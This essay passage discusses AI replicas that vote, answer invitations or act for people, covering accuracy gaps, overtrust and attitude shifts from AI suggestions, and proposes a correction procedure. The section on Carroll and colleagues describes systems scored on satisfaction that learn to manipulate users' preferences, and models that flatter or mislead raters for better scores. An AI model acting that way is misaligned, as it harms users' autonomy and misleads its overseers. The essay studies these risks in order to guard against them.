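Now suppose that replicas vote instead, matching 90% of people in the first district and 70% in the second, with mistakes equally likely in either direction. The expected number of votes in favour is 58 in the first district (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) and about 45 in the second (0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 62). The proposal now passes by about 103 to 97, although everyone still has one vote and nobody has changed their mind.

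If replicas vote correctly with probability *q*, a group's expected margin shrinks to 2*q* − 1 times its true size. A group keeps 80% of its margin at 90% accuracy, 40% at 70%, and 24% at the Stanford agents' 62%. If accuracy were 80% in both districts, the proposal would still be expected to fail, because both margins would shrink by the same proportion. Errors that all lean towards the model's own opinions could do more damage, since they would add votes to one side instead of just weakening both.

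Peng and colleagues found that replicas serve educated, well-off and politically moderate people better than others. In Fulay and colleagues' simulation, choosing a trustee role shifted the votes of Republicans and poorer people much more than those of other groups. Project Deal adds another possible disparity, because a richer citizen could buy a stronger model.

Differences in quality between agents are easier to defend in a market than in a vote. People already hire better or worse estate agents, and a seller who dislikes an offer can refuse it, as long as she makes the final decision. A voter who loses because her neighbour had a better replica is still bound by the resulting law. An association that allows replicas to vote should therefore be much stricter about their quality than a website for second-hand bicycles.

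Giving everyone the same model at public expense would remove the advantage of wealth, but the model would still be more accurate for some people than others. It would have more information about people who have written more, and would do better with people whose views resemble those it tends to express. Using a single model would also give the company that built it influence over every ballot. The organisers could measure accuracy for each group by asking a random sample of people to vote themselves and comparing their votes with their replicas' votes. They could then refuse to count replicas' votes if the gaps in accuracy between groups were large enough to change the result. They would have to set this limit beforehand, or the losing side in a close vote would suspect them of choosing it to suit the result.

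## Correcting the replica and keeping it from reshaping the person

Suppose Ruth is five months into her year in Porto and lets her replica answer invitations from home. Some former colleagues invite her on a walking week in the Lake District in May. The replica declines because her email contains a dozen refusals of group trips. Ruth reads the reply and is annoyed, because she would have said yes.

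### Three causes of the same complaint

The replica may have been wrong about her from the start. Perhaps her husband hated group trips, and she refused them for his sake while wishing she could go.

Ruth may also have changed. Perhaps she did dislike groups until January, when she went walking with strangers in Porto and enjoyed it.

Or the replica may have changed her. Every Sunday since she arrived, it has asked whether she feels lonely and listed nearby group activities. After twenty Sundays, she has started to describe herself as lonely and to think she needs company.

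Ruth's correction is the same in all three cases: "I would have said yes to that." Simple software would respond by noting in its memory that she likes group trips. Each case needs more than that, but the correction would seem to have worked because the software's next answer would match hers, whatever had caused the mismatch.

- If the replica misread the old refusals, the builder has to find out what else it inferred from them. It may have turned down other invitations that Ruth never heard about.
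- If Ruth changed in January, the replica's earlier refusals were not mistakes. The builder should give the new preference a start date and leave the older record alone.
- If the Sunday questions changed her, the builder should stop them and wait before treating her new wish as evidence. Otherwise the replica will be learning from its own effect on her.

A preference can also change for more than one reason. If the replica suggested the January walk and Ruth loved it, the suggestion started the change, but her own experience confirmed it. Friends talk each other into pottery classes too, and few people would doubt that the resulting love of pottery is authentic.

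Some mismatches occur because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. People changed their answers to these pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. So if Ruth disagrees with her replica once about a close decision, she might change her own answer a week later.

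Some participants also took fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why a person changed. The builder of Ruth's replica therefore needs other evidence, such as Ruth's account of her reasons and a record of what the replica had been showing her.

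### Whether approval shows that a replica is accurate

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on Ruth's own answer about whether the replica represents her well. Fell worked with 12 people in the UK, chosen to cover a range of ages and experience with AI, to build AI agents that would represent their preferences about home energy.

Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description of the participant. They corrected the description in a video interview of about an hour. They then answered up to three test questions, such as whether suppliers should be allowed to offer a cheap tariff that bars customers from using cookers and kettles in the early evening, and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the model revised the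 description using the participant's comments, and the agent could try again.

Later, the participants completed a survey about five new scenarios, and the agents answered the same questions separately. In that survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

The agents' answers didn't justify this confidence. Some agents took the same side as their person on every new question, and others on almost none. A person and their agent held strongly opposed views only once, but milder disagreement was common. The agents never gave a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. In one scenario, electric cars would charge more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent supported it and the person opposed it, often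 because they might need the car urgently.

The agents did best on questions where the participants agreed with one another. These are also the questions an agent can answer with the least information about the individual.

When participants rated their agents, they had not seen this comparison, only the interview, in which the agent could revise an answer they disliked. Fell suggests several other reasons for their confidence, and calls the combination an "overtrust engine". People tend to accept general descriptions as personal ones (the Barnum effect) and to overvalue things they helped to make (the IKEA effect). They may also remember an agent's successes better than its failures, and like answers that make them sound considerate.

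Some participants also moved towards their agent's view. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he decided that he only minded other people controlling them. The agent may have helped him express what he already thought, or it may have changed his mind.

The study can't show how common overtrust is, and Fell doesn't claim it does. It also can't show that taking part caused the trust, because no comparison group received a ready-made agent. The survey answers don't reveal anyone's true preferences either, because few people have settled views about energy tariffs. Fell therefore puts more weight on patterns across all the agents. The agents were more decisive, more abstract and more alike than the people, which no participant could have noticed by looking at one agent.

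Even so, the study casts serious doubt on using approval to test accuracy. Nearly everyone gave the top rating, whether their agent agreed with them on everything or on almost nothing, so the ratings can't separate accurate agents from inaccurate ones.

People may also approve of an adviser for reasons other than its conclusions. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured 121 people's values and showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas. One adviser appealed to the values the person ranked higher but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose this adviser 40% of the time, more often than the one that matched only the decision or the one that matched both. They may have wanted a sympathetic challenge, which is reasonable, but the result means Ruth could like a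 replica that shares her values and still draws the wrong conclusions from them. Participants were more cautious about letting an adviser act on their behalf, with 38% wanting none of the three, compared with 12% for consultation.

A rough calculation shows how little one approval is worth. Suppose the replica is right on 70% of questions, and Ruth approves 95% of its right answers. Assume that she also approves 74% of its wrong answers, about the share of swapped photographs that people missed in the choice-blindness experiment. Then

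chance that an approved answer is right = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.74) = 0.75.

Her approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 75%. Her rejection is much more informative, since it raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 30% to 69%. She would probably notice more errors about her own house than about photographs of strangers, but her approval would still be weaker evidence than her rejection as long as she missed many errors. Silence is even weaker evidence than approval, as the low rate of revision on Habermolt suggested.

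### How far suggestions move people

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues describe two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that measured how AI suggestions affect opinions. Participants wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

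A survey after the task showed that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants didn't notice the bias or their own change of view. The researchers also tried warning people before or after they wrote, but Naaman told Scientific American that nothing helped.

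Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's attitudes more than ready-written arguments for the same position did. The researchers attribute this to people persuading themselves when they write a view in their own words. That can't be the whole explanation if attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text.

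*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another mechanism. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but something similar could happen to Ruth. If her replica drafts three replies to her daughter and she could honestly send any of them, she may never think of a fourth that would have suited her better.

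AI text can also shift people's attitudes when they are only reading. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some with an AI-written summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than did those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle.

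None of these experiments used a replica, and the autocomplete study used a deliberately biased assistant. The surveys also don't show how long the changes lasted. But a replica can favour one side without being designed to, because its answers tend to drift towards those of the underlying model. Ruth might also be less wary of a suggestion that sounds like her.

Such shifts would also distort tests of accuracy. Suppose the replica places Ruth at 4 on a five-point scale of enthusiasm for group trips, when she is at 3. If its suggestions move her to 3.5, its error falls by half, although it has learned nothing about her.

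### When the software is scored on her satisfaction

If developers train a system to raise a person's satisfaction, they may reward it for changing the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed. Carroll and his co-authors instead let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how they rate events, including their beliefs and mood, and allow the system's actions to change it. If *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) is the rating a person in state θ gives to action *a*, a system scored on satisfaction month by month is trained to maximise

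*R*<sub>θ₁</sub>(*a*₁) + *R*<sub>θ₂</sub>(*a*₂) + … + *R*<sub>θₙ</sub>(*a*ₙ).

The system can increase this total either by doing things the person already rates highly or by bringing about a θ that produces higher ratings.

In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, it loses 100 points by his existing standards. But this turns him into a believer, who gives it 100 points for each one after that, so its total score is positive from the third showing onwards. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive Bob, because training reinforces whatever has scored well.

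Ruth's personal agent could have a similar incentive. Suppose she now rates a month at home 4 points and a month in which the agent helps her travel 6. The agent could instead spend two months sending her articles about the dangers of travelling alone. She would rate those two months 3 points each, but afterwards she would be content at home and rate every month there 8. Over a year, helping her travel earns 12 × 6 = 72 points, and discouraging her earns 2 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 86.

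Scoring the agent over a shorter period would remove this incentive. Over four months, helping her travel scores higher, 24 to 22. But short periods encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait headlines, which attract attention at first but later reduce trust. Carroll and colleagues find no scoring period that prevents all these kinds of influence.

### Which self should judge the change

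A developer could try to fix the problem by choosing whose ratings count. The table continues the invented example. The contented Ruth is Ruth as she would be after reading the articles. She gives 8 points to any month at home, including the two months of articles, and 3 to a month of travel.

| Whose ratings count | Help her travel | Discourage her | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is each month | 72 | 86 | 48 |
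| Ruth before the agent does anything | 72 | 46 | 48 |
| Ruth as she is at the end of that plan | 72 | 96 | 48 |
| The contented Ruth | 36 | 96 | 96 |

The earlier Ruth's ratings favour helping her travel, which seems right. But a system that always follows the earlier self can't respond when someone changes for good reasons. If Ruth came to hate travelling, the agent would keep booking trips because she used to want them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, so it encourages that thinking.

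The later Ruth's ratings favour the articles by 96 points to 72. This standard is appealing because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives the agent a reason to produce whichever later self will be easiest to please. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in a common way of training language models, in which people rate a response after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering or misleading them.

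The most cautious standard permits only what every self would accept. Carroll and colleagues require that, for every state θ the person could reach, the plan must score at least as well as if the system had done nothing:

total rating of the plan under θ ≥ total rating of doing nothing under θ.

In Ruth's case, only doing nothing passes this test. The earlier Ruth would reject the articles, by 46 to 48, and the contented Ruth would reject the travel, by 36 to 96. The contented Ruth would exist only if the agent had talked the real Ruth out of travelling, yet her preferences can rule out the trip the real Ruth wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their standard will often allow only inaction, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the same criticism in *Constructive Alignment*.

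The scores alone don't show that manipulation produced the contented Ruth, so they give no reason to exclude her on that ground. A course of swimming lessons that Ruth dreaded for two months and then loved could have exactly the same scores as the articles. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

Kanwal and Tran propose combining several limits. The person's later self must endorse what happened, the system must not set their short-term wants against their deeper values, and there is a cap on how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs. The contented Ruth would endorse what happened, so her protection would depend mostly on the cap. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the influence was fair. One true sentence, such as news that her daughter is moving away, might change Ruth's plans more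 than two months of misleading articles.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, and each either could allow bad influence or was too cautious to be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. For Ruth, the best test is probably to tell her what the agent sent and why, and ask whether she accepts having changed in that way, much as Christman's historical theory would suggest. This is only possible if somebody kept a record. Her answer would not be conclusive, since the same articles may have influenced it.

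### A correction procedure for Ruth

The following procedure would keep that record and help her builder to tell the three causes apart. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Correction starts with a log of everything the replica does in Ruth's name. For each action, the log stores the passages the software retrieved, their dates, and everything the replica asked or suggested to her on that subject in the previous three months. It should store the passages themselves rather than the replica's explanation, because a language model can write a plausible reason afterwards that had nothing to do with its answer. It should also label everything the replica wrote. Otherwise the next version will find the replica's polite refusals in Ruth's mailbox and treat them as evidence that she dislikes company. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on a similar loop, in which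 a system's recommendations contaminated its later training data. The users became more alike and the system served them less well.

Once a month, Ruth answers ten questions before she sees the replica's answers. Some should come from decisions it recently made for her, and a couple should appear twice in different words, to show how often she contradicts herself. One month's result means little, because a replica that is right 80% of the time will still match her on six or fewer out of ten about one month in eight. Over three months, it would match her on 18 or fewer out of 30 only about one time in a hundred, so a score that low would be good evidence that something has gone wrong. Fell suggests restricting agents to the kinds of action on which they have been shown to match the person, so if the replica keeps failing to match Ruth on invitations, it should stop answering them.

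The same questions can help detect influence. The builder picks half of the topics at random and stops the replica from raising them with Ruth for three months. If her answers move towards the replica's predictions mainly on the topics it still raises, its suggestions are probably affecting her. Because the test uses one person's answers, it will reveal only a large effect.

When Ruth disagrees with something the replica did, she can press one of two buttons. "You got me wrong" makes the software search the log for other actions that relied on the same evidence. "I have changed my mind" records a new preference from that date and leaves the old one in place for earlier years. Most people in the autocomplete study didn't realize their views had changed, so the software checks the log each time Ruth reports a change of mind instead of relying on a "you changed me" button. If the replica had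 been raising the subject, it stops for a month, and then Ruth answers a plainly worded question about it. Until she answers, the replica doesn't use the new preference to make decisions for her, but it still follows her direct instructions, such as to book the walking week.

Correcting the memory does nothing for people who have already received a wrong answer. When Ruth says "you got me wrong", she gets a list of the affected actions, starting with those she can still reverse. She can write to her colleagues, explain that software declined for her, and ask whether there is still a place. A vote on holiday lets is harder to repair, because a neighbour may already have taken bookings. Revoking the replica's authority wouldn't undo that vote, so she would have to ask the other owners to reopen it. If she has only changed her mind, she owes nobody an explanation and can make a new request.

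Finally, every permission and inferred preference has an expiry date. Six months seems reasonable for most, and less after an event like a bereavement. Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' choices, and the models usually became less accurate over the sessions for participants whose answers and apparent priorities were least stable. Renewing a permission or preference should mean asking Ruth the question again with no answer filled in, because if she saw her old preference beside a "keep" button, she would probably press it.

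The times in the table are guesses, for a replica that handles invitations, bookings and small purchases.

| Step | Ruth's time in a year | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 hour 45 minutes, if she looks up two entries a week | An inference from weak, old or replica-written evidence |
| Blind comparison | 3 hours | Errors she would have approved, and some influence |
| Two buttons | 45 minutes | A change of mind recorded as an error, or the reverse |
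| Repair | 1 hour 30 minutes, more after a serious mistake | Harm that continues after the memory is correct |
| Expiry | 1 hour | Slow change that never leads to a complaint |

That comes to eight hours. A replica that saves Ruth ten minutes a week saves her less than nine hours a year, so the full procedure makes sense only if it does much more for her than that. If she is willing to spend only one hour, she should spend it on four blind comparisons and let every permission she doesn't renew lapse. The buttons help only when she notices something is wrong.
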